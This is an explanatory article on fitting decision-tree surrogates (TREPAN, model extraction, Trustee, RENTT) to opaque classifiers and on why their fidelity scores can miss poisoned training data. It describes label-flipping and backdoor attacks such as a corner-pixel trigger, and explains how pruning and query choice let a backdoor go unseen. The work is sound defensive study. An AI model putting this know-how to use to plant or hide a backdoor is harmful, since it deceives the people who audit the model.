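# Using decision-tree surrogates to explain how poisoned training data changes a model's behaviour

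## Opaque classifiers, decision trees and poisoned training data

A surrogate tree is a small decision tree that imitates a classifier too complicated for anyone to read. Analysts run the classifier on many inputs, record its outputs, and train the tree to reproduce them. A person can follow the tree from top to bottom, so it offers a rough account of how the classifier behaves. Such an account is useful partly because someone who tampers with a classifier's training data can change its behaviour without leaving visible signs in the finished model.

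A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, for example emails into spam and legitimate mail, or images of handwritten digits into the ten numerals. It works from features, the measured properties of each input, such as how often a word occurs or how bright a pixel is. A learning algorithm usually derives the classifier's rules from a training set, a collection of examples that are each labelled with a class. Ordinary training does not check these labels, so if a picture of a 7 is labelled as a 1, the algorithm treats it as an example of a 1.

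### How a decision tree works

A decision tree classifies by asking a series of questions about single features. The guide to a widely used software library, scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, includes a very small one for iris flowers, which sorts three species by the width of their petals. Written out, it amounts to three rules:

- If the petal is at most 0.80 cm wide, the flower is *Iris setosa*.
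- If the petal is wider than 0.80 cm but at most 1.75 cm, it is *Iris versicolor*.
- If the petal is wider than 1.75 cm, it is *Iris virginica*.

Each question in the tree is at a node, and the top node is the root. The numbers 0.80 and 1.75 are thresholds. A leaf is an end point, where the tree assigns a class. Each path from the root to a leaf is an if-then rule, and *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (2026) treats that path as the explanation of the prediction.

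The learning algorithm has to choose the questions, and for that it needs a measure of how mixed the classes at a node are. A common choice is Gini impurity. With two classes, where p is the share of examples belonging to one of them, the impurity is

2p(1 − p)

This is the chance that two examples drawn at random from the node, with replacement, belong to different classes. It is zero when every example has the same label and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the classes are evenly split. (With more classes the formula is the sum of p(1 − p) over all of them, which for two classes comes to the same thing.)

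The second question in the iris tree illustrates the measure. The standard data set has 50 flowers of each species. The first question removes the *setosa* flowers, leaving 50 *versicolor* and 50 *virginica*, so p is 0.5 and the impurity is 0.5. A cut at 1.75 cm puts 54 flowers on the narrow side, 49 of them *versicolor*, for an impurity of about 0.17. The wide side has 46 flowers, 45 of them *virginica*, for an impurity of about 0.04. The average, weighted by each side's share of the flowers, is 0.11, so the cut lowers the impurity by 0.39, whereas a cut that left both sides evenly mixed would not lower it at all.

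The learner makes this calculation for each candidate pair of feature and threshold, splits on the pair with the lowest weighted impurity, and then repeats the process within each of the two new groups. It stops splitting a group when the group is pure or has too few examples to divide, or when the tree reaches the analyst's depth limit. Computer scientists call this procedure greedy because it takes the best split available at each step, without checking whether a worse split would allow a much better one further down the tree.

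Greedy trees have some known faults. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, cite several studies in which globally optimal trees were a few percentage points more accurate on new data than greedy ones. CART, the standard greedy algorithm, can also favour features with many possible thresholds over plain yes-or-no features, because each extra threshold is another chance to produce a large drop in impurity (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026, *Interpreting Random Forests*).

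Instability is the more serious problem for anyone who hopes to detect tampering from a decision tree. Breiman (2001) found that removing a random 2–3% of a training set could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error, and took this as one sign that many different models usually describe the same data about equally well. An attacker may well alter more of the data than that, but because such a small random change can alter a tree's shape, a changed tree is weak evidence on its own that anyone has attacked the data.

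### Why other classifiers are hard to read

Breiman graded single decision trees A+ for interpretability but B for prediction. The usual way to improve prediction is to grow many trees. In a random forest, each tree trains on its own random sample of the data and considers only a random subset of the features at each split. The forest then assigns a new input to the class that the most trees predict. On a set of handwritten postcode digits, Breiman's single tree misclassified 17.1% of the test images and the forest 6.2%. The gain was much smaller on some other datasets, such as a diabetes set where the error fell from 25.3% to 24.2%.

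Random forests have been graded A+ for prediction and F for interpretability. A single tree can be easy to read, but a forest contains too many to read together. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) fits a single tree to predict household income from a US social survey, and four sentences explain it completely. The paper also fits 500 trees by boosting, a method in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. Each of these trees asks up to six questions on a path and so can have up to 64 leaves, which means a full account of the ensemble could take up to 32,000 sentences. The ensemble explains 55% of the variation in income on new data, against 28% for the single tree. Random forests also typically contain many deep trees, which *Beyond Point Prediction* (2026) gives as the reason people struggle to follow the paths behind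 even one prediction.

A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums. It stores what it has learned in its weights, which may number in the billions. No single weight corresponds to a rule, so the network has no rules to count as a decision tree does.

A black-box model is any classifier whose outputs an analyst can observe but whose reasoning nobody can practically read. This can be because the model is complex or because it is secret. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also counts proprietary models as black boxes, even when their calculations are simple. In both cases, if the owner allows queries, the analyst can build a surrogate tree using only the inputs they submit and the answers the model returns.

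### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning is deliberate tampering with training data to change what a model learns. The standard vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Adversarial Machine Learning* dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2008, researchers trained a spam filter on spam padded with words from legitimate mail, and it began to block mail that people wanted.

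Label flipping changes the labels of training examples but not their features. Attackers can use it to worsen a model's overall performance, though NIST notes that this may require poisoning a large share of the training examples. They can also target one group of examples by flipping labels only within that group, so that the model makes errors on it and works normally elsewhere.

A backdoor is behaviour, learned in training, that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In BadNets, the first backdoor poisoning attack, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choosing. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to that class. Testers usually measure a backdoor's strength by its attack success rate, which is the share of inputs from other classes that the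 model assigns to the attacker's chosen class when the trigger is added.

Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tested label flipping and a backdoor attack under the same conditions. They used two collections of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), with 8,000 training and 2,000 test images from each. They represented each image as a list of 784 pixel values. They trained three kinds of classifier: logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which both separate classes with straight boundaries, and a random forest of 100 trees. They retrained each one with 5%, 10% and 20% of the training data poisoned. For label flipping, they gave randomly chosen images a random wrong label. For the backdoor, they stamped a white square, three pixels by three, in the corner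 of the chosen images and relabelled them as class 0. They measured ordinary accuracy on clean test images.

The results at the 20% rate were as follows.

| Data | Classifier | Accuracy, clean training | Accuracy, flipped labels | Accuracy, backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 0.9005 | 0.8300 | 0.8980 | 0.9884 |
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 0.8400 | 0.7905 | 0.8285 | 0.9956 |
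| MNIST | Random forest | 0.9475 | 0.9400 | 0.9425 | 1.0000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 0.8295 | 0.7795 | 0.8200 | 0.9867 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear SVM | 0.7665 | 0.7065 | 0.7335 | 0.9939 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 0.8455 | 0.8435 | 0.8445 | 1.0000 |

Flipping labels lowered the accuracy of the two linear models by 5 to 7 percentage points at this rate. The backdoor almost always worked, with success rates from 0.9667 to 1.0000 across all three poisoning rates. The lowest success rate occurred at 5%, the lowest poisoning rate. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.0115 on MNIST, and it rose slightly in three of the eighteen backdoor conditions.

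Khan and Abusager conclude that label flipping shows up in ordinary test scores and backdoors do not. That is broadly right for the linear models but not for the forest, which lost at most 0.0075 in accuracy, or 15 more errors in 2,000 test images, with a fifth of its training labels wrong. On Fashion-MNIST it lost less at the 20% rate than at 5%, which suggests that differences of this size are mostly noise. The linear SVM lost 0.0330 on Fashion-MNIST to a backdoor, more than four times the forest's worst loss to flipped labels, so accuracy alone would have drawn more suspicion to the backdoored SVM than to the forest trained on flipped labels.

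The experiment was also small, as Khan and Abusager acknowledge. It used classical models, a conspicuous trigger, fairly high poisoning rates and a single fixed random seed. It supports the modest claim that a classifier can perform well on clean test data and still contain a backdoor that works almost every time. It does not show whether a surrogate tree would have exposed either attack, because they measured scores and fitted no such trees.

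### Three separate questions

Someone who suspects poisoning may want to know whether the model is poisoned, how the poison changed its behaviour, or which training examples caused the change. People often call all three "detection", but each question requires different evidence, and the defences that NIST lists tend to address only one.

Model inspection tests whether a model is poisoned. Meta Neural Trojan Detection, for example, trains a second classifier to predict whether a given model has a backdoor. The prediction can be correct without describing the trigger. Trigger reconstruction tries to recover what the poisoning changed. Neural Cleanse, for instance, searches for the pattern that most reliably makes a model misclassify test inputs. Methods for finding the poisoned examples usually start from the training set. One early method discards an example if adding it to the training data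 lowers the model's accuracy. Influence functions, a statistical technique, estimate which training examples mattered most for a particular prediction.

A surrogate tree is most useful for showing what changed in a model's behaviour, because its rules describe that behaviour in terms of features. The tree still has to be compared with something, since a strange rule may reflect a peculiarity of the clean data. It is much less useful for learning about the training examples, because two different training sets can produce models that give identical answers, and the same surrogate tree would then fit both.

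### A tree of the data and a tree of the model

An analyst with a poisoned training set and a classifier trained on it can fit two different decision trees, only one of which is a surrogate. The surrogate tree is trained on the classifier's predictions and does not use the labels in the training set. A tree trained on those labels instead shows what a tree-learning algorithm learns from the poisoned data, independently of the classifier.

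A decision tree fitted to observed outcomes is easy to confuse with a surrogate tree fitted to another model's predictions, because the same algorithm can grow both and the results look alike. Mairhöfer and colleagues distinguished them when they compared twelve ways of making random forests readable, using 67 benchmark data sets and 11 simulated settings. They included a tree fitted to the observed outcomes as a point of reference and treated the trees fitted to the forest's predictions as separate methods.

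Khan and Abusager's MNIST experiment suggests how much a tree fitted to poisoned training labels can differ from a surrogate fitted to the model's answers. At the 20% flipping rate, 1,600 of the 8,000 training labels were wrong, and a tree fitted to them would learn from all of those errors. The forest still classified 94% of the clean test images correctly. A surrogate tree fitted to its answers on similar images would learn from labels of which only 6% were wrong, compared with about 5% if the forest had trained on clean data. The first tree could therefore be badly distorted while the surrogate barely changed. The surrogate would be the more accurate guide to the forest, because the forest itself had changed very little.

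A surrogate copies only a model's predictions, so even the right kind of tree does not fully explain the model's reasoning. Mairhöfer and colleagues caution that a tree can closely match a forest's predictions while using different variables.

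## How a decision tree is fitted to imitate a classifier

An ordinary tree-learning algorithm can fit a surrogate tree once the model's predictions replace the original labels. *ReasonX* (2026), a paper on software for querying decision trees, uses this approach. The full procedure has five steps.

1. Choose the query data, meaning the inputs on which to run the black-box model.
2. Run the model on them and record the class it predicts for each.
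3. Fit a decision tree to those inputs and predicted classes.
4. Limit the tree's size, either while it grows or by cutting branches afterwards.
5. Run the tree and the model on queries that played no part in the fitting, and count how often they give the same class. This share is the tree's fidelity.

The query data determine which behaviour the tree can describe. A greedy learner weights each side of a split by the number of queries there, so regions with more queries have more influence on the tree. Suppose a loan model treats applicants over 80 oddly, but the query data include nobody over 80. The tree can't learn that behaviour, and it will classify those applicants by extending the rule that fits the people nearest to them.

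The number of queries also matters, especially low in the tree, where each node has fewer examples. If 1,000 examples divide evenly at every split, a node four levels down has about 62 of them and a node eight levels down has about 4. Someone learning a tree from labelled examples usually can't get more of them, but someone fitting a surrogate can generate new inputs and label them by running the model. Much of the work on surrogate trees is about how to generate those inputs well.

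Most analysts fit the tree with a greedy algorithm such as CART. Finding the best possible tree is NP-complete, as *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) notes, so the known exact methods can become very slow as problems grow. Exact solvers have improved, though, and Vidal and Ferry point out that analysts could also use them to fit surrogates.

Limiting the tree's size makes it easier to read but less detailed. A tree of depth 4 has at most 16 leaves, and a tree of depth 10 has at most 1,024. With few leaves available, the learning algorithm uses them for distinctions that affect many queries and omits rare ones. With no limit, the tree can memorise the queries. The final test on held-out queries is meant to detect this, but if those queries come from the same source as the others, they miss the same regions of the input space.

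An analyst can also fit a local surrogate by generating variations of one input and training a small tree on the model's predictions for them. This tree is valid only for that input. Someone looking for poisoning rarely knows which inputs to examine, so the methods below all build global trees, which cover the whole input space.

### TREPAN: new queries at every node

TREPAN, an algorithm from the mid-1990s, addresses the shortage of data low in the tree. Craven and Shavlik designed it for neural networks (*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*), but it works with any classifier because it uses the network only to label inputs.

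TREPAN first replaces the labels of the network's training examples with the network's predictions. Each node of the tree stores the examples that reach it and the conditions on the path from the root. Before choosing a split, the algorithm adds new examples until the node has at least 1,000. It creates each one by drawing a random value for every feature, subject to the path's conditions, and labels it by running the network on it. For example, if the path requires an age over 50, every new example at that node has an age over 50.

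The method draws each feature from that feature's own distribution in the training data. This keeps individual values realistic but ignores how features vary together, so an invented patient may have a child's height and a pensioner's medical history.

Ordinary tree learners usually finish one branch before starting the next. TREPAN instead expands the node with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity)

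where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on those inputs. A node that 40% of inputs reach, with 95% fidelity, scores 0.02. A node that only 10% reach, with 60% fidelity, scores 0.04 and goes first. A node that one input in 10,000 reaches can never score above 0.0001, however badly the tree does there.

TREPAN also uses an unusual kind of split, which can require that at least m of n conditions hold, for example two out of "high blood pressure", "smoker" and "over 60". It first finds the best single-feature split, then tries adding conditions and keeps those that separate the classes better. A node becomes a leaf once sampling gives 95% confidence that the network assigns the same class to at least 95% of the inputs that reach it. In the experiments, trees also stopped growing at 15 internal (non-leaf) nodes.

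Craven and Shavlik compared these trees with trees that C4.5, a standard learner, built from the true labels. The tasks were diagnosing heart disease, predicting the party of US members of Congress from their votes, and recognising two kinds of DNA sequence.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
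| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The TREPAN trees, which imitated the network, predicted the true labels better than the trees trained on those labels, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. On protein-coding DNA the TREPAN trees were also far smaller, with an average of 10 internal nodes against 155 for the C4.5 trees. This is partly because a TREPAN node can combine several conditions, but the TREPAN trees also had fewer conditions in total, 36 against 155. They had about twice as many conditions as the C4.5 trees on promoters, and slightly more on the other two tasks.

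The fidelity figures are good for a readable summary but rather poor for forensic work. On promoters, the tree and the network disagreed on about one test input in seven, an error large enough that it could easily hide an attack that changed the network's behaviour on 2% of inputs.

### Sampling from a model of the inputs

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) also generates new queries at each node, but draws them from a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the training inputs. A mixture of Gaussians describes data as several bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre and spread along every feature. Features vary independently within a cloud, but different clouds can represent different groups, such as older patients with high cholesterol and younger patients without it, so the mixture preserves some of the relationships between features that TREPAN's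 sampling loses.

The tree begins as a single leaf. For each leaf, the algorithm draws n new inputs that satisfy the leaf's conditions, runs the model on them and looks for the best split. It then splits the leaf with the most to gain, and repeats this until the tree reaches its size limit or no split helps. The gain is

G = H(node) − H(left side) − H(right side)

and, for a region C of the input space,

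H(C) = Pr[C] × (1 − Σ Pr[model predicts y | C]²)

with the sum running over the classes y. The part in brackets is the Gini impurity, written in a slightly different form. The factor Pr[C], the chance that an input from the mixture falls in the region, makes common regions count for more. With two evenly mixed classes, a perfect split is worth 0.05 in a region holding 10% of inputs and 0.005 in a region holding 1%.

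An older method, born-again trees, also samples from a distribution, but it draws inputs from the whole space and discards those that do not reach the node. If one input in 10,000 reaches a node, this wastes nearly every draw. Bastani and colleagues sample inside the node directly. They reweight the distribution's Gaussian components by how much of each satisfies the node's conditions, pick one, and draw each feature from that component within the range the conditions allow.

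As the number of samples n grows, the tree provably converges to the one that the greedy procedure would build with unlimited queries. This guarantee covers only sampling noise. A tree of the chosen size may still fail to match the model, and the mixture distribution used for sampling may not resemble the inputs the model will receive in use.

Even the sampling noise takes a lot of data to remove. The team extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model and counted how often nodes in corresponding positions had the same feature and threshold. With 2,000 samples per node, 52% matched, compared with 22% for born-again trees. With 20,000 samples, born-again trees reached 25% and the team's trees reached 67%, so a third of their nodes still differed even though the model was the same.

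#### The diabetes and cart-pole tests

The main test used a random forest that predicted diabetes risk from 384 features, including diagnoses, medications and demographic details. The data covered 578 patients of one healthcare provider. A second test used a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, with four features describing the cart and pole. In both tests, the new trees had higher fidelity than born-again trees and CART trees at every size tried. The new trees also beat CART on all twelve further combinations of data and model, sometimes narrowly. Measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both false alarms and misses, their fidelity to a breast cancer forest was 0.957, compared with 0.945 for CART, and their fidelity to a prostate cancer forest was 0.900, compared with 0.818.

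The diabetes forest itself scored an F1 of only 0.24 against the true diagnoses. A surrogate tree can still describe a poor model faithfully, which is what an investigator wants.

To see whether people could read the trees, Bastani and colleagues recruited 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. The students answered questions about a 31-node diabetes tree and about a rule list, a chain of if-then-else statements extracted from the same forest. They did better with the tree (p = 0.02), although it was larger. On a question that required noticing which conditions applied to patients on arthritis medication, 91% answered correctly from the tree and 65% from the list. On the cart-pole task, where the alternative was an unordered set of rules, the tree's advantage was not statistically significant. The students already knew what a decision tree was, and they were asked what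 the tree predicted, which is easier than judging whether anything in it looks wrong.

A physician's reading of the diabetes tree comes closer to that harder task. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, one part of the tree assigned low risk to anyone with any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. The physician knew of no medical link and suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on reducing their risk. The data fitted this explanation, because patients in the same group with no previous visit had a higher rate of diabetes than patients with one. None of these features was among the forest's 40 most influential overall, so a plain ranking of features would not have revealed the pattern.

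The team also fitted a tree to a forest trained on 402 patients of another provider. This tree included a diagnosis of impaired fasting glucose, which 10% of those patients had. Only 1% of the first provider's patients had the diagnosis, and it never appeared in the trees fitted to that provider's forests. Here a difference in training data did show up in the trees, but nobody had hidden it and it affected a tenth of the patients.

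In their shorter paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) deliberately planted a flaw. They trained forests to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months and included the time until recurrence as a feature, which gives away the answer. Seven-node trees used that feature in all ten trials and placed it at the root in six. They also compared neural networks trained on wine data, some of which performed much worse than others. The feature "chlorides" almost always appeared near the top of the trees for the poor networks and never appeared in the trees for the good ones. Small trees can evidently expose a fault that determines a large share of a model's predictions. Neither experiment tested a fault confined to a few inputs.

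### Trustee: many trees, then one typical tree

TREPAN and the mixture method stop growing the tree at a preset size. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) argue in *AI/ML for Network Security* that this reduces fidelity, because growth can end before an important branch appears. Their program, Trustee, grows large trees and then prunes them. It generates no new inputs and normally uses the model's own training data, relabelled with the model's predictions.

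With the settings that Jacobs and colleagues suggest as a starting point, it works as follows.

1. Draw a random 30% of the relabelled data and divide it into a fitting part and a test part.
2. Fit a tree to the fitting part with CART.
3. Find the test examples on which the tree and the model disagree, and add them to the data again with the model's answers, so that later samples contain more of them.
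4. Repeat these steps 50 times and keep the tree with the highest fidelity.
5. Prune that tree to the 10 branches that classify the most inputs.
6. Do all of this 10 times, and output the pruned tree whose predictions agree best, on average, with those of the other nine.

One explanation therefore requires fitting 500 trees. The repetition seems worthwhile mainly for complicated models. On a task where the largest tree had 1,491 nodes, adding the misclassified examples made trees about 20% smaller and raised fidelity by 2–3%. On two simpler tasks, where the largest trees had 7 and 47 nodes, adding them was unnecessary. The final selection guards against unlucky samples. In 50 runs without it, most trees agreed closely with the others, but a few agreed only about 80% of the time.

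That selection is based only on the trees' predictions, so the selected tree may have an atypical structure even though its predictions are typical.

Pruning is a more serious concern for anyone studying poisoned data. Jacobs and colleagues reason that rarely used branches mostly reflect overfitting and that a reader can ignore them. Removing them is sensible when the goal is to find faults that affect a model's everyday decisions. It also makes the output readable, as one of their unpruned trees had 899 nodes. But a targeted attack that changes the model's behaviour on a few inputs would produce the kind of branch that pruning removes. The user can ask for more branches, but because the sampling is random, a new run will usually start from a different tree.

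Along with the tree, Trustee produces a trust report to help a specialist look for three kinds of problem.

- The report shows the pruned tree with its features, thresholds and the number of inputs on each branch. If a handful of features accounts for most predictions, the model may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the world the model is meant for. The task may also just be easy.
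- It covers what happens when the user removes the most important features, retrains the model and extracts a new tree, several times over. If accuracy hardly falls, the data probably contain many spurious correlations that can stand in for one another.
- It plots the values that the important features take in the data, so that the specialist can judge whether real inputs would look the same.

The second check requires retraining the model, so someone who can only send queries cannot do it. No part of the diagnosis is automatic. Jacobs and colleagues say that one confirmed problem is enough to show that a model is untrustworthy, but that finding none does not show that it is trustworthy. Their case studies concern network traffic with accidental flaws, not deliberate attacks.

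### Using the network's weights

An analyst who has a neural network's weights can convert the network directly into a tree that computes the same function, instead of fitting a tree to imitate it. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for this called RENTT.

The method relies on a common type of neuron, the ReLU, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each neuron is therefore either on or off for a given input. Once we know which neurons are on, the rest of the calculation up to the output layer reduces to fixed weighted sums of the original features. The tree has one level for each neuron. Each node tests whether its level's neuron is on, and each leaf stores the formula that applies given the results of those tests.

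The tree can become very large because each additional neuron can double the number of paths. Five hidden neurons allow 32 on-off patterns, and the 96 in one of the paper's networks allow about 8 × 10²⁸. RENTT limits the tree's size by building only the branches that a supplied data set reaches. Extrapolating from smaller runs, Monke and colleagues estimate that RENTT would need 31 to 630 GB of memory for a network with 10,000 hidden neurons, while an earlier exact method would need at least 2 × 10²³ GB.

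The tree matches the network exactly on the supplied data, but a new input may activate a combination of neurons that the data never produced, and then the tree has no path for it. An input carrying a backdoor trigger could well be such a case. The tree is also hard to read, since each test involves a weighted sum of potentially all the features. Monke and colleagues call the trees too complex to understand and reduce them to scores for how much each feature contributes.

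Random forests and boosted trees can also be converted exactly into a single tree. Vidal and Ferry describe a 2020 method that finds the smallest tree that gives the same predictions as the ensemble on every input. That tree may still be large, and even checking whether a given tree is equivalent to a given ensemble is NP-hard.

Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, train a neural network, the I-Net, that takes another network's weights as input and outputs a small decision tree. The I-Net outputs a feature and a threshold for each internal node, and the probability of a class for each leaf. To train it, they generate many artificial data sets, fit a network to each, and adjust the I-Net so that each tree agrees with its corresponding network on the data that network was trained on. The trained I-Net can then produce a tree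 for a new network without querying it.

On eight real data sets with 9 to 23 features and two classes each, the I-Net's trees had a mean fidelity of 86.2%, compared with 59.7% to 73.2% for trees fitted to randomly generated queries, depending on how Marton and colleagues generated them. The comparison is fair for someone who has the weights but no data. However, the I-Net was trained on networks that had been trained on ordinary artificial data, so there is no particular reason to expect it to detect a backdoor in a network's weights.

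### Where the queries come from

For one of those eight data sets, a poor choice of queries produced a badly misleading tree. The network predicted whether credit card customers in Taiwan would default. A surrogate tree fitted to 10,000 artificial queries agreed with the network on 82.7% of such queries, but on only 25.3% of the real data. The tree first split on whether a customer had paid more than 373,000 in a particular month, which was true of 6 customers out of 30,000. Almost everyone else ended up in a single leaf that predicted default. More queries of the same kind did not help. Without real data, nobody could have seen the problem, because the only available test was agreement on artificial queries, which was high.

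Real data avoid this because they resemble the inputs the model usually receives. But if someone may have poisoned the training set, the choice of real data matters a great deal. In Khan and Abusager's backdoor experiment at the 20% rate, 1,600 of the 8,000 training images had the white square in the corner. A surrogate tree fitted to the model's predictions on those training images would have 1,600 examples of how the model responds to the square. If the tree were fitted to predictions on clean test images instead, it would have no such examples and could reach high fidelity without any sign of the backdoor.

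An analyst can draw any number of queries from a fitted distribution, but only of the kinds it can represent. Suppose that in the same experiment the nine corner pixels are white only in the poisoned images. If an algorithm draws each pixel separately from the training data, as TREPAN does near the root, each corner pixel is white with probability 0.2, so all nine are white with probability 0.2⁹, or about once in two million queries. (TREPAN also keeps the original training images, which would still contain the square.) A mixture of Gaussians could generate the square more often if one of its components represented the poisoned images. A mixture fitted only to clean images would not learn to generate it.

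Marton and colleagues argue that a surrogate should match the model mainly where data are dense, because people are less interested in how the model treats inputs that do not occur in reality. This is reasonable for a bank explaining its credit decisions, but it does not apply to poisoning. An attacker can choose which inputs occur, and a backdoor is useful to the attacker because ordinary data do not trigger it.

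The remaining option is deliberate variation, in which the analyst changes only chosen features of real inputs. Bastani and colleagues used it to test whether getting a smoker to quit would lower the predicted risk of diabetes, and Jacobs and colleagues altered individual bytes of network traffic to test whether a model depended on them. Deliberate variation can produce inputs that no data set contains, including ones with a trigger, if the analyst changes the right features together. The analyst can also control how prominent a behaviour is in the tree. If half the queries contain a suspicious pattern, the learner gives that pattern half the weight, however rare it is in practice. The fidelity score then measures how well the tree matches the model on this artificial mixture, so the analyst needs a separate score on ordinary data to know how well it matches in normal use.

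## How fidelity is measured and what a high score can hide

An analyst measures a surrogate tree's fidelity on N held-out queries:

fidelity = (queries on which the tree and the model predict the same class) / N

The true labels do not appear in this formula, but fidelity still limits how far the tree's accuracy can be from the model's. Wherever the tree and the model agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements can make one more accurate than the other. On the same labelled test set, therefore,

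|accuracy of the tree − accuracy of the model| ≤ 1 − fidelity

In Craven and Shavlik's DNA-promoter task, the difference in accuracy was far below this limit. Fidelity was 85.7%, so the network's and the tree's accuracy could have differed by up to 14.3 percentage points, but the network was only 3.0 points more accurate. With two classes, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so the network alone was right on about 8.7% of the test inputs and the tree alone on about 5.7%. Most of these disagreements cancelled out in the accuracy figures. Similar accuracy is therefore poor evidence of fidelity. Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate can disagree on as many as 20% of inputs.

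### Overall fidelity and small groups

Suppose an analyst tests a surrogate of a loan model on 1,000 applicants, 40 of whom are over 80.

| Applicants | Number | Agreements | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80 | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Everyone else | 960 | 946 | 98.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The tree is wrong about the model's treatment of nine in ten of the oldest applicants, yet its overall fidelity is 95%. This is possible because overall fidelity is an average of the group fidelities, weighted by group size. A group with N_g cases and fidelity F_g contributes N_g × F_g agreements. Adding these up and dividing by the total number of cases N gives

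F = Σ (N_g / N) × F_g

which here is 0.04 × 0.10 + 0.96 × 0.985, or about 0.95.

The same rule gives the worst possible fidelity for a group. In the worst case every disagreement falls inside it, so for a group that makes up a share w of the cases,

F_g ≥ 1 − (1 − F) / w

If a tree's overall fidelity is 95%, its fidelity must be at least 90% on a group containing half the cases and at least 50% on a group containing a tenth of them. In a group containing 5% of the cases or fewer, the tree could disagree with the model on every case. Raising overall fidelity to 99% only lowers that cutoff to 1%, and inputs with a backdoor trigger may be rarer still in the test data.

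Testing on more queries of the same kind makes the fidelity estimates more precise, both overall and for the small group, but does not change each group's weight in the overall figure. The small group's estimate is very uncertain here, because 4 agreements out of 40 are compatible with a true fidelity of anywhere from about 3% to 24%. An analyst who already suspects a group can draw extra queries from it and report its fidelity separately.

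Even if the tree and the model agree on all 1,000 randomly drawn queries, a perfect fidelity score, their true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Vidal and Ferry therefore distinguish fidelity on a finite sample from functional equivalence, which requires the same answer on every input in the domain.

Analysts can also calculate fidelity for each leaf. *ReasonX* defines this as the estimated probability that the black-box model gives the leaf's prediction. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) likewise scores each rule on the cases it covers. These scores help readers decide which parts of a tree to trust, but readers can still miss errors in a small group. If the tree has no split on age, the applicants over 80 may share a leaf with 460 other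 people. The 36 cases in which the tree and the model disagree about these applicants would then lower the leaf's fidelity by only 7.2 points.

### Rare classes and the one-leaf tree

A high score can also mean little when a model gives one answer most of the time. If a model classifies 95% of network traffic as benign, a tree with a single leaf that always predicts "benign" has a fidelity of 95% and explains nothing. The best one-leaf tree's fidelity equals the share of the model's most common answer, so that share is the baseline for judging a larger tree.

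Two other measures give rare classes more influence. F1, which Bastani and colleagues used for their medical trees, concentrates on one class. If the model flags M cases, the tree flags T, and both flag B of the same cases, then

F1 = 2B / (M + T)

Balanced agreement is the average of the fidelity within each class the model predicts, with every class weighted equally. The table below compares the measures for 1,000 network connections, 50 of which the model flags as attacks.

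| Tree | Fidelity | F1 for attacks | Balanced agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leaf, always "benign" | 95% | 0 | 50% |
| Flags 30 of the same 50, plus 20 others | 96% | 0.60 | 79% |

These trees have nearly the same fidelity, but the other two measures show that one of them has learned something about how the model identifies attacks. That tree still misses 20 of the 50 connections that the model flags. Both measures can still hide errors on a small group, because the group can be a small part of a common class.

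### Comparing scores and features

Many classifiers produce a score, such as a 73% probability of default, and then convert it into a class. For a tree that imitates the score, analysts often use R-squared:

R² = 1 − Σ(M(x) − T(x))² / Σ(M(x) − m)²

Here M(x) and T(x) are the scores from the model and the tree, m is the model's average score, and the sums run over the test queries. A one-leaf tree that always outputs m gets an R² of zero, so R² already measures how much a tree improves on that baseline.

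A surrogate can do well on R² and badly on class agreement, or the reverse. With a cutoff of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.49 are almost identical but produce different classes, while scores of 0.99 and 0.55 are far apart but produce the same one. R² also depends heavily on the type of surrogate. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) compared local surrogates, which imitate a model only around a single input. On a diabetes data set, ordinary decision trees reached an R² of 0.562, linear models 0.886, and a hybrid of decision tree and neural network 0.920. An ordinary tree approximates a smooth slope in steps, and a small tree has few of them.

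All these measures concern outputs, which Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, call external fidelity. Internal fidelity concerns whether the surrogate reaches its predictions in the same way as the model. They describe it as hard to assess. A common approach is to rank the features by importance in the model and in the surrogate, and then compare the rankings with a statistic such as Kendall's τ:

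τ = (pairs of features in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

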